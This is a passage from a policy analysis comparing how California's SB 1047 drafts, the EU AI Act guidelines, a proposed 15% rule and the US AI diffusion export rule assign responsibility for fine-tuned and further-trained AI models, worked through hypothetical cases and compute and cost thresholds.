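The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests for whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how those tests dealt with post-training modifications. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records of its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm.

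Some duties covered only the derivatives that a developer controlled. The developer had to secure these derivatives, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases were not limited to derivatives the developer controlled. The most important decision for the developer of an open-weight model therefore came before publication. The developer could not recall copies afterwards, and the bill did not require it to.

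If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For Model M, those maximums would be $15 million and $45 million, in addition to damages. M's developer could not use a licence to pass its liability on to modifiers, because the bill made such terms void.

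### February: every copy stays with the original developer

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had a much simpler rule. It defined a derivative as any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or any combination of a model with other software, and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The main safety duties applied to developers of covered models that were not derivatives.

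Under this version, no amount of further training could turn a copy into a new model. The company in Case 3 could spend $45 million on continued pretraining without taking on those duties. But M's developer had to consider dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The Senate passed the bill with this rule in May, by 32 votes to 1.

Case 4 shows the opposite problem. The starting model was trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it, so its developer had no duties under the bill. The modified copy still counted as a derivative, so the modifier had none of the main safety duties either, no matter how capable the copy was.

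The February text also covered a model trained with less compute if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This "similar performance" test would have helped the law keep up with better training methods, which have let models such as Kimi K2.5 outscore the original GPT-4 with less compute.

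The test would have been hard to apply because developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody was known to have trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. The May draft kept a version of the test, worded as "similar or greater performance". In June, lawmakers removed it and added the $100 million cost test. This made it much easier for a company to tell whether the bill applied to its model, but it also removed the only part of the definition based on what a model could do.

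### June: 25% of the original compute

The 5 June draft of *Senate Bill No. 1047* set the first limit on the original developer's responsibility. Under that draft, a copy stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. This is a relative threshold, like the one-third test the EU later adopted.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a trade summary of the June changes, lists derivative models among the bill's sticking points. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi called the 25% rule "The Big Fix". The old rule had made one company responsible for models that another company might have largely retrained. He also wanted the bill to state that fine-tuning included further pretraining. The draft's definition probably already covered this, since it included any adjustment of a model's weights with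 new data after initial training.

Modifiers cannot apply a percentage threshold without knowing how much compute was used to train the original model, and developers of open-weight models often do not publish that figure. The draft therefore required developers who provided access in a form that made fine-tuning possible to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the 25% line. M's developer might have met this requirement by publishing only M's training compute, 5×10^25 operations.

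The 25% rule had a gap, however. A copy that crossed the line was no longer a derivative, but it became a covered model only if its training also used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The draft did not specify whether the original training counted toward those totals. In Case 3, the copy is a covered model if M's original training counts, because the totals are then 2.6×10^26 operations and $195 million. If only the modifier's own training counts, the totals are 6×10^25 operations and $45 million, which fall short of both thresholds, and neither M's developer nor anyone else would have been responsible for the copy.

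### Late June: a fixed number of operations

The 25% rule lasted about two weeks. For its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing it with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, and the legislature printed an amended bill on 20 June. Under the committee's wording, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with that much compute would create a new covered model and become its developer, which also closed the gap in the 25% rule.

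The committee did not explain why it preferred a fixed number to a percentage. One advantage of a fixed number is that modifiers need to know only how much compute they used themselves. The duty to tell them how much compute was used to train the original model was removed from the bill along with the percentage.

For a model that only just passes 10^26 operations, the fixed number is 30% of the original compute, which is slightly more lenient to modifiers than the 25% rule. For larger models it can be much stricter, since it is only 15% of the original compute for Model M and 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. A company that added 4×10^25 operations to M would have had no duties under the 5 June draft, but two weeks later it would have been the developer of a new covered model.

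The committee had serious doubts about the size of the threshold. It said the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through further training using nearly a third of the original compute, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It made a rough comparison with GPT-4, which leaked specifications suggested OpenAI had trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee took to be about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million tokens of original training.

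This comparison is weaker than it looks because a change in behaviour may be harmless, as when a company uses 100 examples to make a model write in a particular style. But Case 1 supports the committee's general point, since removing a model's refusals takes a similarly tiny share of the original compute.

Lowering the threshold would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for more copies, but only by putting the bill's full duties on people who had done much less training. The committee instead proposed letting a new state body revise both compute thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

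Under the earlier drafts, a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and argue that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee amended the bill to make developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. It also replaced a loose definition of "developer", which had included anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with one based on who trained the model.

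### August: a $10 million minimum

When the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the bill in July, the fine-tuning limit was still measured only in computing operations. On 15 August, Wiener announced further amendments, including a rule that fine-tuning could create a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. A comparison of the bill's versions on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex shows that rule in the text of 22 August.

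Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations. The $10 million rule was meant to protect open-source development. The Government Operations Agency, which had taken over updating the thresholds, could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount. Even if it had cut the threshold to 10^23 operations, a modifier who spent less than $10 million would still have had no duties. The $10 million figure would have risen each year with inflation.

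At 2024 prices, the new test did not change who counted as a developer. Encode Justice, another sponsor, had told the Assembly committee that training with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, or $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the new minimum. The test did protect modifiers against a stricter threshold in future, and it gave small companies a clear figure to check against their budgets.

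Another August amendment dealt with open models that several parties had already modified. A company that downloads a model may not know how much fine-tuning earlier modifiers did, and it could have worried that its own small addition would push the total over the threshold. Calvin wrote that people would have obligations only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from deliberately splitting a large run.

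Because of that protection, it is unclear who would have had the duties for some models fine-tuned by more than one company. Suppose one company fine-tunes M with 2×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company then adds another 2×10^25. Each spends $15 million. The final model has had 4×10^25 operations of fine-tuning, which looks like enough to make it a new covered model, but neither company did enough to become its developer.

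### Objections about open models, and the replies

The recorded opposition came largely from trade associations. In letters quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could be liable for uses they had no control over, and that this would make it harder for them to release open models. It argued that the user who intended harm should be responsible.

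The Chamber also criticised the requirement for a "full shutdown". In the February text, this meant stopping every copy and derivative in the possession of "a person", without specifying who, but a developer cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. The committee largely resolved this objection by agreeing to limit the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled and assuring open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

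The objection about liability was harder to answer. In August, the sponsors changed the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. They also limited critical harms to those that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be liable if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

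This protects developers whose models made no difference to the outcome, but it is less helpful to the developer of a highly capable open model. Someone with the $3 million budget of Case 2 could not have afforded the $150 million needed to train M from scratch, so M's release probably would have enabled whatever harm followed. The developer's defence would then depend on whether it had taken reasonable care, including by testing what modifiers could do. That meant considering fine-tuning runs of up to 3×10^25 operations, which would cost $22.5 million at M's price per operation.

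The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, argued instead that the bill favoured existing models and their derivatives, and that this would lead to fewer new models and entrench the largest companies. This argument is not very persuasive when applied to small competitors, because a company that trained a new model for less than $100 million would have had no developer duties either. It is stronger when applied to a well-funded newcomer choosing between training its own large model and modifying someone else's.

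### Two readings of the derivative clause

The August amendments added the $10 million figure to the definitions of both a derivative and a covered model. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

On a literal reading, the fine-tuning had to use no more than 3×10^25 operations and also cost more than $10 million. For Model M, only fine-tuning between about 1.3×10^25 and 3×10^25 operations would qualify. The copies in Cases 1 and 2 cost far too little, so they would not be derivatives.

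On a broader reading, the compute and cost tests form a single threshold, so a fine-tuned copy of a covered model remains a derivative until the fine-tuning meets both and creates a new covered model. The table compares how the two readings treat such a copy.

| Compute used for fine-tuning | Cost | Literal reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3×10^25 | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative |
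| Up to 3×10^25 | Over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Over 3×10^25 | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative |
| Over 3×10^25 | Over $10 million | New covered model | New covered model |

The grammar supports the literal reading. The bill used almost the same phrase about cost in its definition of a covered model, where it plainly added a second condition, and a court would need a reason to read the phrase differently a few lines later.

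The June and July versions of SB 1047 treated every cheap fine-tune as a derivative, and Calvin presented the $10 million figure as protection for modifiers. He gave no sign that the sponsors also wanted to release the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

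The literal reading also has strange consequences. An unmodified copy of M would be a derivative, and so would a copy connected to a search engine, but a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $75 to remove its refusals would not. The bill also defined fine-tuning as something done to a covered model or a derivative. If the $75 copy was neither, another company could add 6×10^25 operations to it and argue that it had never fine-tuned a covered model. A court would probably have preferred the broader reading for these reasons, but the governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

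Even on the literal reading, M's developer would have had to address the risks of post-training modifications, including cheap fine-tuning, in its safety protocol. The attorney general could also have argued that M itself had materially enabled any harm that a cheaply fine-tuned copy caused.

The separate test for fine-tuning would have no purpose if the first part of the definition already covered every fine-tuned copy of M, even the cheap ones. That part applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations at sufficient cost, and it could be read to cover the copies because each has all of M's training behind it. California's later law, SB 53, explicitly counts the original training and later fine-tuning together.

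Lawyers could easily misread the clause. The technology law blog Inside Global Tech said that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3×10^25 operations, but the bill set that figure as the maximum. The description of new covered models caused less confusion. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), for example, correctly listed both the operations and the cost as requirements.

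### Starting from a model that was never covered

The bill's rules on fine-tuning applied only when the starting model was already a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that further training of a smaller model, such as one trained with 10^25 operations, apparently would not have counted toward the thresholds.

This could have left out some very large models. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9×10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and another company adds 9×10^25 more. The total is 1.8×10^26 operations, which would cost $135 million at M's price per operation. The model would be covered if one company had done all the training, but on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, splitting it between two companies would have meant that there was no covered model and nobody had a developer's duties.

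A developer whose own training of an existing model used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million would presumably have been covered under the ordinary test for newly trained models. Below that level, coverage depended more on the starting model's history than on the finished model's capabilities.

### The effect of falling compute prices

A threshold in dollars covers less as compute gets cheaper, because the same money buys more training. The $10 million test takes over from the operations test at the price where 3×10^25 operations cost exactly $10 million:

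$10,000,000 ÷ (3×10^25 ÷ 10^18) ≈ $0.33 per 10^18 operations

Above that price, any fine-tuning that reaches 3×10^25 operations also costs more than $10 million, so only the number of operations matters. Below it, a developer can fine-tune a model with more than 3×10^25 operations and still have no duties. The table shows the effect, ignoring inflation adjustments, which would have raised the dollar thresholds.

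| Price per 10^18 operations | Operations that $10 million buys | Fine-tuning needed to create a new covered model | Original training needed for a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10^25 | 3×10^25 | 10^26 |
| $0.75 | 1.3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |
| $0.33 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |
| $0.10 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

If the price started at $0.75 and halved every two years, it would reach $0.33 in a little over two years. Case 3 would fall outside the bill at about $0.17, when its 6×10^25 operations would cost $10 million. A new model the same size as M would fall outside it at $0.50, but M itself would stay covered because the bill used the price at the start of training.

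The agency could not have corrected for this, because lowering the compute threshold would have imposed no new duties on anyone below the dollar minimum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noticed the same weakness in the $100 million test, and wrote that the legislature might have to change the figure if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

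Read literally, the derivative clause would also have stopped applying to any fine-tuned copy if compute prices fell far enough. It covered copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At prices below $0.33 per 10^18 operations, no copy could meet both conditions.

A dollar threshold is a reasonable way to spare people with little money, as the sponsors intended, but it is a poor measure of danger over time. If a training run that costs $20 million one year costs $5 million a few years later, the resulting model is no safer, and more people can afford to make it.

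### The four cases under each version

The table shows who would have had a developer's duties for the modified model under each version of the bill, using M's price of $0.75 per 10^18 operations.

| | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: $75 to remove refusals | M's developer | M's developer | M's developer | M's developer, on the broader reading |
| Case 2: $3 million of reinforcement learning | M's developer | M's developer | M's developer | M's developer, on the broader reading |
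| Case 3: $45 million of continued pretraining | M's developer | The modifier, but only if M's original compute counts | The modifier | The modifier |
| Case 4: heavy training of a smaller model | Nobody, unless the starting model met the similar-performance test | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Cases 1 and 2 have the same result under every threshold, although the second uses 40,000 times as much compute as the first, because neither modifier comes close to 25% of M's compute, 3×10^25 operations or $10 million. The bill's effect in both cases therefore depended on what M's developer had done before releasing the weights.

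In Case 3, the modifier used twice the threshold number of operations and spent more than four times the threshold amount. It would have needed a safety protocol before fine-tuning began and an outside audit later. The bill did not make clear whether a penalty would be a share of the modifier's own $45 million or of the full $195 million behind the model. M's developer would also have had some responsibility, because its protocol had to consider whether someone could use M to create another covered model that might cause critical harm.

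Case 4 is the clearest failure. Its modifier used more than four times as much compute as the modifier in Case 2, yet no version of the bill from 5 June onward could have applied to it. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is probably a real example. Cursor used roughly 3.3×10^25 operations for its share of the training, which is above the bill's fine-tuning threshold. But the threshold would not have applied, because the starting model, Kimi K2.5, was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

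### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill's focus on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

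The first of these criticisms also applies to the rules on further training. A developer could take a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and make it much more capable at one dangerous task without coming under the bill. The similar-performance test might have caught some of these models, but lawmakers had replaced it in June with the $100 million minimum, which tied the bill even more closely to size and cost.

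## Thresholds set as a share of the original compute

California's lawmakers put a threshold of 25% of the original compute in a draft of SB 1047 and dropped it after about two weeks. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, chose one-third for much the same purpose.

The case for a percentage comes from scaling laws, which suggest that when compute grows by a given proportion, the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks by a fixed proportion, whatever the model's size. An extra 10^24 operations doubles the compute behind a model trained with 10^24 operations, but adds only 0.5% to Model M's. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations counts these as the same amount of change, while a percentage threshold counts the first as much larger.

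### What the AI Act says about modified models

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. These parts of the Act bear on modified models:

- Recital 97 recognises that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new models.
- Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. It gives the example of adding information about the changes, including new sources of training data, to the model's existing documentation.
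- Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.
- Recital 111 counts fine-tuning before deployment toward that total, along with pretraining and synthetic data generation.

None of them settles when a modifier becomes a provider. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* points out that recital 97 mentions new models without giving the conditions under which a model counts as new. Recital 111 helps determine how much compute went into a model, but not who its provider is. Pistillo and Villalobos also find it unclear whether "cumulative" includes all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some minimum.

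### The one-third test

The Commission answered the question in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that has happened, the guidelines use compute:

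added compute > original compute ÷ 3

For Model M, the threshold is 6.7×10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million. For the smaller starting model in Case 4, it is 2×10^24 operations, which would cost $1.5 million.

Sources differ slightly on how firm the one-third threshold is. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which the Commission will generally presume a significant change above one-third of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical. It states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold.

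The difference matters most when a cheap modification makes a model more dangerous. In Case 1, someone spends $75 to remove M's refusals. The Commission could argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk, which the general standard explicitly covers. The FAQ suggests that the Commission does not plan to do so, and a hobbyist who relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission did.

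The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, though, they constrain the Commission, which has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. Under the Act as adopted, its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission has also promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, so the fraction could change.

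### How the final text differs from the April draft

The Commission consulted on a draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and some law-firm notes describe only that draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final version and gives the same one-third figure for both. The final version applies that figure only to downstream modifiers. If the original provider trains its own model further, the result always counts as the same model.

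The Commission also raised the threshold for considering a model general-purpose to 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had set a lower threshold, citing examples of models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that such models were not representative of those the Act should cover.

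This second change also affects modifiers, because the one-third test matters only for general-purpose models. Like the one-third figure, 10^23 is only an indication. The rules exclude a model above it that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, and they cover an unusually capable model below it.

### When the original compute is unknown

To apply a threshold set as a share of the original compute, a modifier needs to know what that compute was. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required developers to give modifiers the information they needed. The EU guidelines instead provide substitute thresholds for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The substitute is one-third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

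| Starting model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model M (2×10^26) | 6.7×10^25, or $50 million | 3.3×10^24, or $2.5 million |
| Case 4's starting model (6×10^24) | 2×10^24, or $1.5 million | 3.3×10^22, or $25,000 |

The substitutes are much stricter than the ordinary test for any model well above the relevant threshold. For M, the limit falls by a factor of 20, to 3.3×10^24 operations, which changes the result in Cases 2 and 3. The modifiers in those cases add 4×10^24 and 6×10^25 operations respectively. Both amounts are below one-third of M's compute but above the substitute limit. If M's developer had kept the model's training compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the same modifications would have made both modifiers providers.

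Being stricter when less is known makes some sense, and the rule gives modifiers a good reason to look for an estimate. But the secrecy burdens only the modifier, even though the original developer could end it by publishing one number. Modifiers would also be tempted to prefer a high estimate of the original compute, since it would allow them more further training.

### What a modifier has to do

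A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Recital 109 limits these duties to the modifier's own changes. If the modifier releases the model under a suitable open-source licence, it may be exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training content.

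Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

A modified model can be presumed to pose systemic risk because the starting model already exceeded 10^25 operations, or because further training takes the total past that level. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

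These heavier duties are harder to limit to the modification. A company can document its own data separately from someone else's, but it cannot test only its own share of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, because the model has one set of weights and an evaluation tests them as a whole. A modifier could reasonably rely on the original provider's tests, if available, for risks that its own training was unlikely to affect.

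The one-third test and the 10^25 presumption can also give conflicting results. Suppose a company adds 2×10^24 operations to another company's model that took 9×10^24 to train. The total of 1.1×10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modifier has added only 22% of the original compute, and the original model is still below 10^25. Under the one-third test alone, nobody would be the provider of the modified model. The Commission could still apply the general standard and argue that crossing the threshold was itself a significant change in systemic risk.

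### Further training by the original provider

According to Orrick, everything the original provider does to a model after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. This includes specialised fine-tuning and work others do on the provider's behalf.

The one-third test is meant to determine whether responsibility for a model should pass to someone new, and no one new is involved when the original provider does the further training. That provider already has duties for the model and must keep its documentation up to date, so calling the result a new model would mostly add paperwork. Companies update their models often, and a rule that treated some updates as new models would also encourage them to plan training around the threshold.

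If the original and further-trained versions are treated as one model, the added compute still counts. If a provider trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and later adds another 4×10^24, the total is 1.2×10^25, which is above the threshold on the natural reading of "cumulative".

Whether further training creates a new model depends heavily on who does it. Moonshot AI roughly doubled the training compute behind Kimi K2 to make Kimi K2.5, which under this approach would probably still be the same model. If another company had downloaded Kimi K2 and done exactly the same training, it would have become the provider of a new model. This difference is odd if the purpose is to measure how much a model has changed, but reasonable if it is to make sure someone is responsible for the model.

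### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower percentage for a different purpose. They were writing about US Executive Order 14110, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have fine-tuned a model from below the threshold until its total training compute was well above it, without clearly coming under the order.

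They considered counting all further training, as the EU does, but decided against it because that would include training to make a model safer or more useful and would give regulators far too many models to follow. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They suggested counting further training only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute, either in one run or in several added together. The percentage determines whether the added operations go into the total, which must still exceed 10^26, but not who the developer is.

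They wanted the line to fall where further training begins to create new general capabilities, and looked for the smallest improvement that a researcher could reliably detect. Their source was the paper behind Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, which measured how a model's error on new text (its test loss) falls as compute grows. The derivation has three steps:

1. In the Chinchilla data, test loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to training compute.
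2. To be 95% sure that a model has really improved, its loss therefore has to fall by about 2%.
3. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to about a 4% drop in loss.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula seems to be the wrong one. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), splits the loss into a part that shrinks with more training and a floor of 1.69 that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part above the floor.

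For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the paper's equation gives a loss of 1.94, of which about 0.25 is above the floor. A 2% fall in the whole loss is 0.039, or nearly 16% of the part that can shrink:

0.843^(−1/0.15) ≈ 3.1

A developer would therefore need about three times the original compute, an increase of more than 200%. A larger model, whose loss is closer to the floor, would need an even bigger increase. By the proposal's own reasoning, hardly any further training would count as creating a new model.

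This does not make 200% the right threshold, because the figure depends on how noisy the measurements are. Better measurements would lower it without changing what any model can do. The figure reflects the smallest change in loss that researchers can detect, which is not the same as the smallest change that matters for safety.

### Whether loss is a good guide to danger

The proposal also assumes that loss on ordinary text tracks the abilities a regulator cares about. Lower loss tends to go with greater general ability, but loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Because very little of that text involves planning laboratory work, a model could become much better at such planning while its average loss barely changed. Removing a model's refusals may not lower its loss at all.

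Loss on text from the relevant field is probably a better guide, as it was for code in Cursor's experiments with a small model.

A further assumption is that compute spent on specialised data has about the same effect as more pretraining. If it did, adding 10% to a model's compute would produce a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. Minerva, the mathematical version of PaLM, added about 10% and had a compute-equivalent gain of about 5, even on its easier tests. The choice of tests probably inflates that figure, but not enough to explain the difference.

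Pistillo and Villalobos include a chart in which three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, scored higher after less than 10% added compute. None of that training would have counted under a 15% rule. The rule might still suit a regulator who wanted to catch people retraining a model and calling it fine-tuning, the loophole that worried Pistillo and Villalobos.

### An error in the worked example

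To illustrate the proposal, Pistillo and Villalobos write that models developed with 1.5×10^25 operations would come within the US threshold. Adding 15% to such a model brings the total to about 1.7×10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. A modifier would have to add 8.5×10^25 operations, or 567% of the original compute, to reach it.

A likely explanation is that 1.5×10^25 is 15% of 10^26, so the example may give the amount of further training in place of the size of the starting model. A model would need to have been trained with about 8.7×10^25 operations for an addition of exactly 15% to bring it to 10^26.

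The mistake affects one of their supporting arguments, that regulators could manage the rule because fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model above 1.5×10^25 operations. This is the wrong group to count, because a modifier with enough compute could start from a smaller model. Their argument about cost holds up better. Under their rule, a model would need at least about 1.3×10^25 operations of further training to cross the threshold. At their price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, this would cost about $13 million, so the rule would not affect individuals and small research groups.

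### The percentage test in the US export rule

The United States briefly had an export rule with a percentage test for further training of open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting pretraining and all later training together.

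Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also wanted people to be able to fine-tune these models. A company that trained an open model further and kept the new weights private was therefore exempt too, unless the further training exceeded the higher of two limits:

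- 2.5×10^25 operations
- 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one

The introduction to the rule gives the first limit as 2×10^25, which conflicts with the text of the control. The latter would normally prevail.

The second limit is a percentage of the compute needed to match the best open model in the world at the time, using the most efficient published methods. SB 1047's 25% draft instead used a percentage of the compute that went into the company's starting model. The second limit is therefore the same for everyone, whether they start from a small model or a large one. The two limits are equal when matching the best open model takes 10^26 operations. Above that level, the percentage sets the limit, which rises as open models improve.

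The bureau measured further training against what was freely available because it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting anything much better than what they could already download. A modifier did not have to find out how much compute its starting model had used. The rule made the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy responsible for estimating the compute used to train the best open model.

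The same rule set a true relative threshold elsewhere, in its conditions for approved data centres abroad. According to the copy in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), operators of these centres generally could not train a controlled model outside the United States and 18 listed allied countries. They could fine-tune one outside those countries if the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original.

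Another threshold covered distillation. If one unpublished model had generated the data for more than 10% of a new model's training operations, the new model's total had to include the operations used to generate the data and to train the model that generated it. The EU guidelines' one-third test does not cover this case, because it applies only to modifications of an existing model.

The rule had little chance to work in practice. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports.

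### The four cases and Composer 2

The table assumes that the original compute is known. For the export rule, it also assumes that M is the most advanced published model and that the modifier keeps the new weights private.

| | EU: is the modifier a provider? | 15% proposal: does the added compute count? | US export rule: does the modified model need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 0.00005% added | No | No | No |
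| Case 2: 2% added | No | No | No |
| Case 3: 30% added | No | Yes | Yes, for most destinations |
| Case 4: 300% added | Yes, of a systemic-risk model | Yes, but the total is below 10^26 | No, the total is below 10^26 |
| Composer 2: about 300% added | Yes, probably of a systemic-risk model | Yes, but the total is below 10^26 | No, the total is below 10^26 |

The EU and export rules give different results in Case 3. The modifier spends $45 million and uses six times as many operations as the EU requires for a presumption of systemic risk, but it is not a provider under the EU rule because M took so much compute to train. It would become one if it added another 6.7×10^24 operations, at a cost of about $5 million. Under the export rule, the limit would have been at most 5×10^25 operations, or 25% of M's compute, so the modified weights would have needed a licence. If a better open model had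 then appeared that took 3×10^26 operations to match, the limit would have risen to 7.5×10^25 and the weights would no longer have needed one.

The EU test handles Case 4 much better than SB 1047, which did not cover it. The one-third test applies to general-purpose models of any size, and this modifier used nine times the compute needed to meet it.

Cursor's Composer 2 is close to Case 4, assuming that Cursor offers it in the EU. Cursor has said that about a quarter of the compute came from Kimi K2.5, which means Cursor added about three times the original compute. The one-third test depends only on this ratio, so Cursor would count as a provider unless its added compute were about nine times smaller.

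The conclusion about systemic risk is less certain because it depends on the absolute numbers. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, the total is about 2.3×10^25 operations. It would be below 10^25 only if Kimi K2.5 took less than half the compute Epoch estimates. Composer 2.5's total is roughly 3.9×10^25 operations, so the estimate could be further off without changing the conclusion.

Cursor might argue instead that Composer is not a general-purpose model because Cursor built it for programming. Under the guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks may not count as general-purpose, but the examples given, such as sharpening images or modelling the weather, are much narrower than programming. The guidelines also treat code as a kind of text. The argument looks weak because programming involves reading instructions, planning, searching and writing in many fields, and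 Composer began as a general model.

### Larger models and larger exemptions

Case 3 illustrates the main objection to relative thresholds. The more compute the original developer used, the more a modifier can add without becoming responsible for the modified model. The table shows the EU's threshold for models of different sizes.

| Original compute | Further training allowed before the one-third line | Cost at M's price |
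|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3×10^22 | $25,000 |
| 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | $2.5 million |
| 2×10^26 (Model M) | 6.7×10^25 | $50 million |
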